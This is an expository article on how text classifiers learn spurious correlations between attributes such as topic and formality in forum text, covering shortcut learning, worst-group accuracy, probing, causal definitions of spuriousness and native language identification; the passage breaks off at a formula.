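# Correlated attributes in naturally occurring text and the classifiers that learn from them

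## What does it mean for a text classifier to be confounded?

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories. Examples include spam filters, moderation tools, and classifiers that guess a writer's native language from an essay or a person's mental health from their posts. A classifier is confounded when a second attribute of the text can stand in for the one its builders want it to detect. This can happen because nearly all classifiers learn from examples, and many attributes of text from the web and forums are correlated. People on a job-hunting forum, for instance, write differently from people on a model-railway forum, and about different things. A classifier meant to detect how people write can therefore get most answers right by detecting what they write about, but it will then fail on texts that break the usual pattern.

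### How a classifier learns

In statistical terms a classifier estimates p(y | x), the probability of the label y given the features x of a text. Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, define the task this way. To build one, a developer starts with a training set, a collection of texts that already carry the correct label. The model assigns a probability to each possible label of each text, and a loss function turns the mismatch into a number, low if the correct label received a high probability and high if it did not. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's internal parameters, over many passes through the data, so as to make the average loss as small as possible:

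$$L(\theta) = \frac{\ell(f_\theta(x_1),\, y_1) + \dots + \ell(f_\theta(x_n),\, y_n)}{n}$$

Here n is the number of training texts, x_1 and y_1 are the first text and its label, θ denotes the parameters, f_θ is the model with those parameters, ℓ is the loss on a single text, and L is the average loss over all n texts. Minimising L is known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which we call ordinary training from here on.

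The formula contains texts and labels but nothing about which features of a text should matter. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, conclude that a model under ordinary training exploits every correlation in the training data, robust or not. That is probably too strong a claim about any one network, which may use some correlations and ignore others. But it is right about the training objective, which gives the model no reason to avoid a correlation that lowers the average loss.

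### A thousand forum posts

Suppose a developer wants to detect whether a forum post is formal or informal, and collects 1,000 posts, 500 of each. Of the formal posts, 450 are about careers and 50 about hobbies. Of the informal posts, 50 are about careers and 450 about hobbies.

An attribute is any property of a text that can vary, such as its formality, topic, dialect, length or author. The label is the attribute the classifier learns to predict, here formality. Formality is part of style, which is how a writer says something rather than what they say. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *Style or Content?*. Content is what a particular text says, so "I am writing to enquire whether the position remains open" and "hey, is that job still going?" have the same content in different styles. Topic is the broader subject. A post asking about a vacancy and a post complaining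 about a manager differ in content, but both are about careers.

A classifier that uses only the topic labels every careers post "formal" and every hobby post "informal". It gets 450 + 450 posts right and 100 wrong, for an accuracy of 90%, without having learned anything about formality.

A group is the set of all examples that share one combination of label and correlated attribute. With two values of each, there are four groups. The topic reader's 100 errors all fall in two of them. It scores 0% on formal hobby posts and informal careers posts, and 100% on formal careers posts and informal hobby posts. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is therefore 0%.

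Trained networks show milder versions of the same gap. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) measured it on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Words like "never" and "nothing" are much more common in the contradictory pairs because of how paid crowd workers wrote them. Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs combined a negation word with the label "follows". After ordinary training, the language model BERT reached 82.5% accuracy on average and 65.7% on its worst group. The gaps were wider in two image tasks. Models averaged 97.3% at telling waterbirds from landbirds when the background usually matched the bird, but reached only 60.0% on the worst group. For hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where blond men were rare, the figures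 were 94.8% and 41.1%. None of these models scored 0% on its worst group, so they had also learned something about the intended attribute. Real classifiers usually use both attributes, and one that reads only the topic is the limiting case.

### Why a test set from the same source misses it

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a general pattern called shortcut learning, in which a model learns a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. One example is an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them and misses a cow on a beach.

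Developers usually benchmark a classifier on a held-out test set, a random part of the data that they exclude from training. This exposes a model that has only memorised its training texts, but it doesn't expose the topic reader, because a random split gives the test set the same pairing of formality and topic as the training set (up to sampling noise). About nine in ten of the held-out careers posts will be formal too, so the topic reader will score about 90% again. A larger test set from the same forums would only make that estimate more precise.

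The problem is worse if the developer uses the held-out score to choose between models. A classifier that uses only formality, with 85% accuracy in each of the four groups, would score five points lower on the held-out set than the one that uses topic. The developer would then discard the only one of the two that classifies text by formality.

Separating them requires test posts with a different pairing. The table shows the make-up of three 1,000-post test sets and the topic reader's score on each.

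| Group | Same source | Four equal groups | Reversed pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, careers | 450 | 250 | 50 |
| Formal, hobbies | 50 | 250 | 450 |
| Informal, careers | 50 | 250 | 450 |
| Informal, hobbies | 450 | 250 | 50 |
| Accuracy of the topic reader | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Accuracy of the formality reader | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The topic reader's accuracy is the share of posts that follow the original pairing. It behaves the same way in all three columns, and only the mix of posts differs.

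A distribution shift is a difference between training and test data, such as a change in the mix of topics or in the proportion of formal posts. In the table, every test set is half formal and half about careers, and only the association between the two changes. The probability that a careers post is formal is 0.9 in the source, 0.5 with equal groups and 0.1 with the pairing reversed. Landeiro and Culotta call this confounding shift and write it as p_train(Y | Z) ≠ p_test(Y | Z), where Y is the label and Z is the correlated attribute. Their example is a classifier that predicts from tweets whether the author smokes. If 90% of the women in the training data smoke and 50% of the men do, the classifier learns to treat words that women use more often as evidence of smoking. If only 10% of the women among new users smoke, it still treats those words as evidence of smoking, even though most of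 the women don't smoke.

As long as the link stays the same, they note, accuracy should suffer little. This is only a limited defence of the topic reader, even if it will only ever see posts from the same forums in the same proportions. Small training sets can contain a link that the wider population lacks, and Landeiro and Culotta stress that links in user-generated text also change over time. Even without any shift, the topic reader misclassifies every formal hobbyist and informal job-seeker, and all its errors fall on these two groups.

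An experiment by Liu and colleagues resembles the comparison between the two imaginary classifiers. They trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to tell apart two English translations of the Bible, which share their content and differ only in style. In one condition, each passage appeared in only one of the translations, so recognising the passage was enough to identify the translation. The resulting classifier scored 94.9% on test data with the same arrangement but 55.3%, little better than chance, on data where both translations supplied the same passages. A second classifier, trained on shared passages, scored 86.7% on test data arranged like its training data and 87.4% on the other test, so it was better at telling the styles apart despite its lower matched score.

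The reversed column also has a real counterpart, with the roles of style and meaning exchanged. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite texts in a formal or casual register so that the register correlated with the label, which was the emotion in a comment or the star rating of a review. BERT's accuracy on emotions was 89.1% when the test texts kept this pairing and 30.2% when they reversed it. On star ratings, it fell from 60.8% to 41.5%.

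### Correlated, encoded, used

A spurious correlation is a correlation between an attribute and the label that the classifier should not rely on. Which correlations count as spurious depends on what the classifier is for, and researchers dispute it. A shortcut is a spurious correlation that a trained model does rely on. Many authors use the two terms interchangeably. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021), for example, informally defines a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something that an analyst thinks should not matter, which makes it a property of the model rather than the data. The distinction is useful because people who say that a classifier "picked up on topic" may mean that topic correlates with the label, that the classifier should not rely on that correlation, or that it does rely on it, and evidence for one of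 these claims is often poor evidence for another.

Topic and label are correlated in the data, since 90% of the careers posts are formal and only 10% of the hobby posts are. We can check this by counting before we train a model, but the count doesn't tell us what the model will do. Training on the same 1,000 posts could produce a classifier that relies on topic or one that relies on formality.

Another claim is that the model's representation encodes the topic. A neural network converts each text into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and computes its prediction from that list. To test the claim, researchers freeze the network and train a small separate classifier, called a probe, to predict the topic from the representation alone. If the probe succeeds, the representation contains information about the topic.

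The last claim is that the model's predictions depend on the topic, so changing a post's topic while keeping its formality fixed changes the prediction. Only this dependence makes the correlation a shortcut and produces the drop from 90% to 10%.

A network can encode an attribute without using it for its task, as Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. From MultiNLI they kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which left 69,652 for training. Tense was constant in these pairs, so it could not help with the task. They trained networks on the pairs and then probed the representations for tense, using separate sentences in both tenses. For one network the probe was right 82.8% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. When the same network was trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses, the figure was 82.9%. Much of the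 tense information came from the word embeddings, numerical representations of word meaning learned earlier from other text. When they replaced these with random starting values, the probe's accuracy for their simplest model dropped from 83.7% to 60.1%, still above chance. The networks were small by present standards, but in any network that can retain information it does not use, finding an attribute in the representations does not show that the network uses it.

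A prediction computed from a representation cannot depend on information that the representation lacks, so *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) treats being able to extract a property as necessary but not sufficient for its use. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point to the same gap between extraction and use in neuroscience. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. For neural networks, they advise removing or altering the information and checking whether the behaviour changes as expected.

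Classifiers that encode an attribute more strongly sometimes also rely on it more. In the Bible experiment, Liu and colleagues tried to match each passage's representation in one translation to the same passage in another. They succeeded more than 70% of the time when passages had predicted the translation during training, and less than 10% of the time when they had not. The fall in accuracy from 94.9% to 55.3% shows that the classifier relied on content, which the matching result alone could not establish.

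### Two meanings of "confounding"

Confounding has a strict meaning in causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect. A researcher wants to know the effect of an exposure A, such as exercise, on an outcome Y, such as health. Age affects both, so a raw comparison of people who exercise with people who do not partly measures the effect of age. Y_a denotes the outcome a person would have if the exposure were set to the value a. There is no confounding, given a set of other variables S, if Y_a is independent of A among people with the same values of S. In *On the definition of a confounder*, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) explain that statisticians traditionally called a variable a confounder if it was associated with both exposure and outcome, but this definition proved inadequate because adjusting for some such variables introduces bias where there was none. They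 propose instead that a confounder is a member of some minimal set of variables that suffices to remove the confounding, where minimal means that no smaller subset of it would suffice.

Work on text classifiers mostly uses the older, looser sense. A classifier doesn't estimate a causal effect, and its builders worry about a second attribute that predicts the label. In *Topics to Avoid*, Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019) use "confound" this way for topics that reveal a writer's native language, as when a classifier predicts "Swedish" because the post mentions Sweden. Their classifier, choosing among ten languages, scored 52.5% on posts from the Europe-related forums of its training data and 25.7% on posts from other forums. Others use the causal sense. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) require the confounder to be a common cause of the text and the label. For example,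 the hospital that a clinical note comes from affects both the wording of the note and the chance that the patient has the condition in question. Grunenwald and colleagues likewise treat confounding as only one of several ways a spurious correlation can arise.

The counts in the forum example are consistent with more than one causal explanation. Writing about careers might lead people to write formally, or a careers forum might attract people who write formally anyway. The topic reader scores 90%, 50% and 10% in either case. From here on, "confounding" therefore means, broadly, that another attribute is correlated with the label in the training data, so a classifier can use it as a proxy for the label. The strict case is called a "common cause". The 1,000 posts are confounded whatever model the developer trains on them, but a classifier has a shortcut only if its predictions depend on the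 topic.

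## Where do correlated attributes in web text come from, and which correlations are spurious?

A count of posts can show that most careers posts are formal, but not why. The reason determines whether the pattern will hold on another forum. Topic and style are correlated on the web for several reasons, and researchers have measured some of them.

### How forums link style to topic

Online communities differ in writing style as well as topic. Khalid and Srinivasan (2020), in *Style Matters! Investigating Linguistic Style in Online Communities*, collected comments from nine communities, covering politics, travel and television on each of three sites: Reddit, its alt-right counterpart Voat, and the anonymous site 4chan. They measured 262 features of style, such as punctuation, readability and the frequency of verbs, and excluded features that could reveal the topic. A classifier that used only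 these features identified the right community for 96% of the test documents, about as well as one that used the content words. Each document pooled a month of a community's comments, so a single post may be much harder to place. Between whole communities, the differences are large. By a standard readability formula, a reader would need 5.3 years of schooling for 4chan's television board and 8.8 for Reddit's politics forum.

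Members have reasons to keep to the local style. *Legends* (2020), a study of folklore on Reddit, cites Tran and Ostendorf's finding that communities responded better to contributions that matched their own style. *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026) describes how moderators enforce local norms in each subreddit (a forum on Reddit), on top of site-wide expectations about language. A comment's formality is also associated with the style of the replies to it, according to *Exploring Linguistic Style Matching in Online Communities* (2023). *Characterizing English Variation across Social Media Communities with BERT* (2021) found that local vocabulary is most distinctive in small, densely connected subreddits with loyal users. Data from niche forums is therefore likely to show stronger links between community and style than data from the largest forums.

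Writers also tend to return to the same places. In *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) drew pairs of posts from 100 subreddits. Two posts by the same person came from the same subreddit about 55% of the time and from the same conversation about 27% of the time. Randomly paired posts by different people shared a subreddit only 1–2% of the time. A person's habits of spelling, punctuation and dialect therefore correlate with the subjects they like to discuss. Distant subjects can have almost separate populations of writers. *Semantic Variation in Online Communities of Practice* (2018) found that Reddit's programming and football communities shared less than 2% of their users. A few prolific people can also set the style of a whole subject, since an active minority of users produces most web content (*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large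 Language Models*, 2026).

The same person may also write differently in different places. *ValueScope* (2024) followed users who commented in two related subreddits and found that they were more likely to adjust their formality than other aspects of their writing, such as humour. Some pairs of subreddits showed little change, including the pair where people ask questions of women in one and men in the other. Wegmann and colleagues give the example, which they did not measure, that people might write more formally about their careers than about their hobbies. The 1,000 imaginary posts follow this pattern. Comparing subreddits can't easily confirm it, because the audience changes along with the subject.

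Dataset builders strengthen these links when they use the forum as the label. This is a form of distant supervision, which means labelling texts by a convenient sign instead of reading them. *Language, Place, and Social Media*, for example, treats subreddits about a country, region or city as an implicit sign of location. When a classifier is trained on such labels to recognise a regional dialect, its training texts also mention the region's street names, politicians and weather. The classifier can then use anything that distinguishes the forum, in style or subject matter, instead of the dialect.

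### What web filters keep

Developers filter much web text before training models on it, and they discard most of what they filter. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that a reconstruction of the RefinedWeb dataset's filtering rules kept 13% of a pool of about 670 million tokens (words or pieces of words). A filter whose decisions depend on both style and topic can change how the two are correlated in the remaining text.

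Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter OpenAI used on GPT-3's training data. It is a simple classifier that separates books, Wikipedia and web pages popular on Reddit from a random sample of the web, and treats resemblance to the first group as quality. They applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, they estimated the effect of each attribute on the score while holding the others fixed. Articles wholly about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and articles about sport scored 25 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. Together, these attributes explained about a third of the variation in scores. Newspapers from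 larger schools and from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas also scored higher. The filter thus selects on topic, style and the writer's background. Its scores did not track literary awards or the factual reliability of news sources.

Newer filters have a similar bias. Many developers now use classifiers that rate how educational a page is from 0 to 5. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. The average score from one widely used filter, FineWeb-Edu, rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and two other filters showed larger increases. About 5–7% of the pages passed the usual threshold of 3 only after the rewrite. The rewriting model surely changed some content despite its instructions, so these figures are approximate,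 but average scores rose in all 26 subject areas examined. Subject matter also affected the scores, with science pages among the highest. *CuraWeb* (2026) found that its own model-based filter rejected pages mainly for garbled text, broken sentences and other faults of form rather than for factual errors, though such a filter is meant to remove garbled text.

These findings might suggest that topic and style are tightly linked everywhere on the web. The broadest measurement points the other way. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted a web corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials, academic writing and question-and-answer forums. They then computed the normalised mutual information between topic T and format F:

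$$\mathrm{NMI}(T;F) = \frac{2\,I(T;F)}{H(T)+H(F)}$$

Here I measures how much knowing one attribute reduces uncertainty about the other, and H measures the uncertainty about each alone. The result is 0 if topic and format are independent and 1 if each determines the other. It was about 0.10 for the corpus, whereas formality and topic in the 1,000 imaginary posts would score 0.53. Most pairs of topic and format were close to independent, but a few, such as software development and documentation, were strongly linked. Format is a coarser attribute than formality or dialect, so finer links could exist within a format. Still, given the low figure, a developer can't assume a strong link without measuring it. Classifiers usually learn from a few chosen sources, where the link may be much stronger than across the web as a whole.

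### Three causal structures

Grunenwald and colleagues distinguish three causal structures through which these processes produce correlations. The table gives a forum example of each, with arrows running from cause to effect.

| Structure | Diagram | Forum case | What can change with the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | label ← forum → attribute | A professional forum attracts careers posts and expects formal writing | The mix of forums |
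| Attribute produced by the label | label → attribute | The label is the topic, and people become more formal when they write about careers | How strongly the topic affects formality |
| Selection | label → kept ← attribute | A filter keeps posts that are formal, about careers or both | The rule for keeping posts |

When two attributes share a common cause, such as the forum a post comes from, they can be correlated across forums but not within each one. Suppose that 90% of the posts on a professional forum are about careers and 90% are formal, while on a chat forum both figures are 10%. The remaining posts on each forum are about hobbies, and topic and formality are unrelated within each forum. If a developer pools equal numbers of posts from the two, 82% of the careers posts will be formal but only 18% of the hobby posts will be. A classifier trained on the pooled posts could use topic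 to predict formality. On the professional forum alone, however, 90% of both careers and hobby posts are formal, so topic doesn't help predict formality there.

When the label produces the attribute, separating the forums doesn't remove the correlation. If people write more formally whenever they discuss their careers, a topic classifier can use formality as a shortcut on every forum where they do so. The shortcut will fail on a forum where people discuss their careers casually. (If formality is the label instead, the attribute, topic, influences the label, but that influence can also weaken on another forum.) In MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs from the previous section, the label produced the negation words, because crowd workers received the label first and wrote a sentence to fit it.

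Selection can create a correlation between attributes that were independent. Take 1,000 posts, with 250 each of formal careers posts, informal careers posts, formal hobby posts and informal hobby posts. If a filter drops all the informal hobby posts, every remaining hobby post is formal, compared with half of the careers posts. A classifier trained on the remaining posts could learn that hobby posts are formal. An educational filter with a fixed threshold could have a similar effect, since a page on a low-scoring subject would need more of the favoured style to pass. Veitch and colleagues give the example of a dataset that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If only excellent horror films get that many reviews but most romantic comedies do, horror and high ratings will be correlated in the data.

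In an experiment, Grunenwald and colleagues built all three structures into the same sets of reviews, news articles and film descriptions, changing a different part of the process for each. For the attribute produced by the label, they inserted a marker that agreed with the label in 70% of the texts from one training source, 90% from another and none of the test texts. For selection, they left the texts alone and chose which ones to include so that the attribute matched the label in the same proportions. For the common cause, they kept its effect on the label fixed and changed how accurately the marker reflected it. The correlation reverses in all three cases, but to anticipate the reversal, a developer would have to watch the writers' habits in the first case, the filter in the second and the mix of sources in the third.

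Veitch and colleagues similarly assume that the causal structure stays the same between training and test data, and that only the common cause or the selection rule varies. This structure determines which statistical pattern a reliable classifier's predictions should show, and they derive training penalties from that pattern.

Counts alone can't identify the structure, but a developer can get more evidence by checking whether the correlation persists within each forum, comparing the data before and after filtering, or following the same writers from one subject to another. Real forums probably combine all three structures, so the question will usually be how much each one contributes.

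### Gardner's proposal: every single-feature correlation is spurious

Knowing where a correlation comes from doesn't settle whether a classifier may use it. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a strict answer for tasks that require understanding language. They argue that no single feature, such as the presence of one word, should carry any information about the label. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. With two labels and features x₁ to x_d, each present or absent, the condition is

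$$p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5 \quad \text{for every } i$$

In other words, among the texts that contain any given word, half should have each label, and any departure from this counts as spurious. The word "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews than in negative ones, but it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. A competent reader works out the meaning from how the words combine, but a model trained on a dataset in which "amazing" predicts the label can classify reviews without doing so.

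Gardner and colleagues model the origin of these correlations as biased sampling. Imagine that a collector draws texts from an unbiased source and, whenever a negative text contains "amazing", rejects it with probability r. Among the texts with "amazing" that remain, the share of positive ones is

$$p(\text{positive} \mid \text{amazing}) = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

If r is 0.5, a source with 100 positive and 100 negative texts yields 100 positive and about 50 negative ones, so about two thirds of the collected texts are positive. Collecting more texts in the same way makes this bias easier to detect but doesn't bring the share back to one half.

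Their test for such a bias compares the observed share p̂ with the share p₀ expected without bias, which is 0.5 for two labels:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p}-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here n is the number of times the word occurs. If 60% of 100 occurrences are in positive texts, z is 2. If 53% of 10,000 occurrences are in positive texts, z is 6. A weak correlation in a common word can therefore be stronger evidence of bias than a larger correlation in a rare word. Gardner and colleagues used a 1% significance level and corrected it for testing about 28,000 words, which puts the threshold for z at roughly 5.

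Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, an older collection of sentence pairs with the same three labels as MNLI, where p₀ is one third. Many words exceeded the threshold, including common ones such as "for", "to", "there" and "near". To test whether a trained model had learned these biases, they gave it single-word inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. On average, the model assigned the label a probability 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for the high-z words. On RTE, a much smaller dataset, the difference for a second model was 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that single-word inputs are unnatural, so the experiment may not show how much those words matter in full sentences.

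Suppose that "salary" and "regarding" both appear mostly in formal posts in the forum classifier's data. Under this definition, the test would flag both words, although "salary" indicates the topic and "regarding" is a real sign of formality. A developer who wanted every word to be uninformative would have to collect informal posts full of formal words.

Gardner and colleagues accept part of this objection. They say that using "amazing" helps if the goal is to classify reviews accurately, and misleads only if the goal is to test whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment. Their definition is therefore better suited to designing evaluations for language models than to building moderation tools or spam filters. For those tools and filters, the test can list suspicious words, but someone still has to decide which ones matter.

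### Eisenstein's pizza grammar

Eisenstein (2022) makes that case with a toy grammar in *Informativeness and Invariance*. Every sentence has three parts: a food, a linking verb that may be negated, and a description, as in "The pizza / was not / too greasy". The label is the sentiment, which in the causal model depends on the verb and the description but not on the food.

The grammar first picks a food and a sentiment together. A number c between −1 and 1 controls how strongly they are linked:

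| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + c)/4 | (1 − c)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − c)/4 | (1 + c)/4 |

If c is 0, the food doesn't predict the sentiment. If c is 0.8, 90% of the pizza sentences are positive and 90% of the sushi sentences are negative, but changing "pizza" to "sushi" in any sentence doesn't change its sentiment. This is the classic spurious correlation, and it can easily change, because another group of reviewers may prefer sushi.

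The grammar then chooses words to express the sentiment. A positive sentence combines a plain verb with a positive description ("was delicious") with probability b₊, and otherwise a negated verb with a negative description ("wasn't disappointing"). A negative sentence combines a plain verb with a negative description ("was disappointing") with probability b₋, and otherwise a negated verb with a positive description ("wasn't delicious").

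Suppose b₊ is 0.9, b₋ is 0.8, and half of the sentences are positive. Negation then appears in 10% of the positive sentences and 20% of the negative ones, so two thirds of the sentences with negation are negative. Positive descriptions appear in 90% of the positive sentences and 20% of the negative ones, so 82% of the sentences with a positive description are positive. Negation and the description each predict the label, even though the data were sampled fairly.

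Negation is uninformative only if b₊ equals b₋, and the description is uninformative only if b₊ equals 1 − b₋. Both conditions hold only if each probability is one half, so people would have to negate half of everything they say about food. A realistic grammar has many more parts and would need many more such coincidences. Eisenstein concludes that individual features will correlate with the label in all but very rare circumstances, so a correlation alone can't identify a problem.

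A feature can also affect the label without being correlated with it. When both probabilities are one half, neither part predicts the sentiment on its own, but adding "not" to a sentence still reverses it. The choice of food, on the other hand, can be correlated with a review's sentiment without altering it. Recognizing this takes knowledge that isn't in the counts, and Eisenstein argues that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without such knowledge.

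He also gives a reason to worry more about "pizza" than about "delicious": how often people mention or praise something varies a great deal between sources, whereas the meanings of words are fairly stable. This rule is reasonable but has exceptions on forums. *Using Sentiment Induction to Understand Variation in Gendered Online Communities* (2018) found that the sentiment of words varies between gendered communities on Reddit. A classifier that learns a correlation that is causal on one forum may therefore still make errors on another.

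Eisenstein's position in this dispute is more useful to developers of classifiers, because calling nearly every word spurious doesn't help them decide what to fix. But his alternative relies on a causal model of the task, and he doubts that anyone can write a complete one for natural language. In practice, developers have to work with partial claims, such as that the sentiment of a film review should not depend on the names of the actors.

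### Features that should have no effect, and features that need context

Veitch and colleagues turn such claims into a requirement on the classifier. Let Z be an attribute that should not influence the prediction, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all values } z \text{ and } z'$$

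For the forum classifier, Z is the topic. An invariant classifier would give a formal post about a job vacancy the same label if the post were instead about model railways and equally formal. The classifier that relies on topic violates this requirement on every post, while the one that relies on formality satisfies it. A naturally written post exists in only one version, so a developer must either create the second version or look for indirect signs of invariance in ordinary data.

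Invariance can also reduce accuracy. For example, a developer may want a classifier to predict whether readers will find a product review helpful while ignoring the review's sentiment. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful. Length then depends on sentiment and also affects the label, so a fully invariant classifier can't use it. Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant classifier may discard information that is useful in every source. This problem doesn't arise when the correlation is what they call purely spurious, meaning that the parts of the text that the attribute influences add nothing to the prediction once the attribute and the rest of the text are known.

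Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that many of the features researchers call spurious are not of this simple kind. They use two quantities from the study of causation. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a text with the feature and the label would lose the label if the feature changed. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that a text with neither would gain the label if someone added the feature. In symbols, for a feature x, a label y and a fixed context,

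$$\mathrm{PN} = P\big(Y(\text{not } x) \neq y \mid x,\, y\big), \qquad \mathrm{PS} = P\big(Y(x) = y \mid \text{not } x,\, \text{not } y\big)$$

where Y(x) is the label the text would have with the feature and Y(not x) the label without it. Averaging over contexts gives one value of each for the feature. The film title "Titanic" has a PN and a PS near zero in sentiment classification, since swapping one title for another rarely changes the opinion. The phrase "the movie is brilliant" has a high PS. The word "not" often has a high PN, because removing it can reverse a sentence, but a low PS, because adding it to a text produces a negative one only in some contexts.

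Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, where PS is the feature's probability of sufficiency. They concede that this may be too strict, since context can modify the effect of almost any feature, which would make almost every feature somewhat spurious. This brings them close to Gardner and colleagues, but they also use the probability of necessity (PN) to separate irrelevant features, which a classifier should ignore, from features that are necessary but not sufficient, which it should use together with their context.

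Their experiments with MNLI show why the distinction matters in practice. They tested two features: an artificial "!!" at the end of a sentence, which is irrelevant to the label, and a large overlap in words between the two sentences, which they classify as necessary but not sufficient. For each feature, they split the texts into two groups, balanced the labels within each group, trained RoBERTa on one group and tested it on the other. Models transferred well between texts with and without "!!", but models trained on pairs with high overlap did poorly on pairs with low overlap, even though overlap had not predicted the label in training. The high-overlap and low-overlap pairs probably require different knowledge, such as synonyms for one and facts about the world for the other. Erasing information about overlap from the model's representation sharply reduced accuracy on the hardest group,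 but erasing information about "!!" did not. Treating a necessary feature as irrelevant can therefore damage the classifier.

### Two hard cases: "not" and sarcasm

Suppose a sentiment classifier learns from forum posts in which "not" is more common in complaints than in praise. This correlation is spurious by Gardner and colleagues' definition. The definition is sensible for a test of comprehension, since a model that answers "negative" whenever it sees "not" will misread "not bad". But it puts "not" in the same class as "pizza", and a classifier that ignored "not" couldn't tell "good" from "not good".

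Counterfactual invariance is the wrong requirement for negation. Changing "good" to "not good" should change the prediction, so "not" can't serve as the attribute Z. Eisenstein's causal model supports the same conclusion, because negation affects the sentiment. The correlation can still be unreliable. The share of complaints among posts with "not" can differ between forums, and a classifier that treats the word as evidence on its own will be less accurate when it does. Eisenstein admits that neither of the two criteria he compares gives a reason to treat "not" differently from "delicious", although many people feel that only "delicious" should count as evidence of sentiment. Joshi and colleagues describe the case best, as one where the classifier should use "not" but is wrong to use it without the words around it.

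Sarcasm is harder because it is partly a way of speaking and partly a change in what the speaker means. A developer who wants a sentiment classifier to be invariant to sarcasm has to imagine a post like "Great, another update that deletes my files" without the sarcasm and with everything else unchanged. If the complaint stays fixed, the plain version is something like "This update deleted my files, and I'm annoyed". The sentiment is the same, so invariance is a reasonable requirement. If the wording stays fixed instead, the post becomes sincere praise from someone who wanted the files gone. The sentiment reverses while the text stays identical, so a classifier could only tell the two apart from outside context. The probability of necessity is near zero on the first reading and high on the second. The developer can't apply either definition without first deciding whether "everything else"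 means the opinion or the words.

Gardner and colleagues' definition doesn't require this choice because it applies to individual words. Sarcasm is also one of their better arguments, since it shows why "great" alone should not determine the label. But handling sarcasm correctly depends on combinations of words and often on knowledge of the situation, so their test can't show whether a classifier does it.

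A classifier can't always detect sarcasm from style alone. "Lovely, it's raining again" is probably sarcastic, and "Lovely, it's sunny again" probably isn't. They differ only in content, so a detector that is invariant to content must give them the same label and get one wrong. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, the content is necessary but not sufficient. If political posts in the training data are more often sarcastic than posts about football, the word "senator" will also predict sarcasm, and a developer could reasonably want the detector to ignore a post's topic while still using its content.

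## What happens when the label is about the writer and the topic gives it away?

Some classifiers try to detect a trait of the writer, such as native language, mental health or identity. A single post rarely states that trait, so dataset builders infer it from something else, often the forum a person uses or a diagnosis they have mentioned. People also often write about where they live, what troubles them and what they do for a living, so the topic of a post can reveal the label even if its style does not.

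### Native language on Reddit

Native language identification is the task of inferring a writer's first language from their English. Finnish has no articles, for example, so a Finnish speaker may leave out "the" and "a", whether the post is about cooking or Finland. Kumar and colleagues wanted their classifier to learn such habits. As the opening section reported, its accuracy roughly halved on posts from forums unrelated to Europe.

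Their data came from a collection of Reddit posts by people with 23 native languages. They kept the ten most common languages, including English, dropped posts of fewer than 50 words and sampled the languages equally, so random guessing would be right about 10% of the time. They trained the classifier on about 260,000 posts from forums such as r/Europe and r/AskEurope. They tested it on two sets of about 32,000 posts each, one from the same forums and one from unrelated forums. The classifier was an LSTM, a type of network that reads text word by word and was common before today's large language models.

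Sampling the languages equally did nothing about topic. On r/Europe, Swedes discuss Sweden and Greeks discuss Greece, however many posts there are from each. To find the words that gave each language away, Kumar and colleagues used a log-odds score that Monroe and colleagues had published in 2008. The score compares how often a word occurs in one group's texts with how often it occurs in everyone else's:

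$$z = \frac{\ln\dfrac{a+\alpha}{A+\alpha_0-a-\alpha}\;-\;\ln\dfrac{b+\alpha}{B+\alpha_0-b-\alpha}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{a+\alpha}+\dfrac{1}{b+\alpha}}}$$

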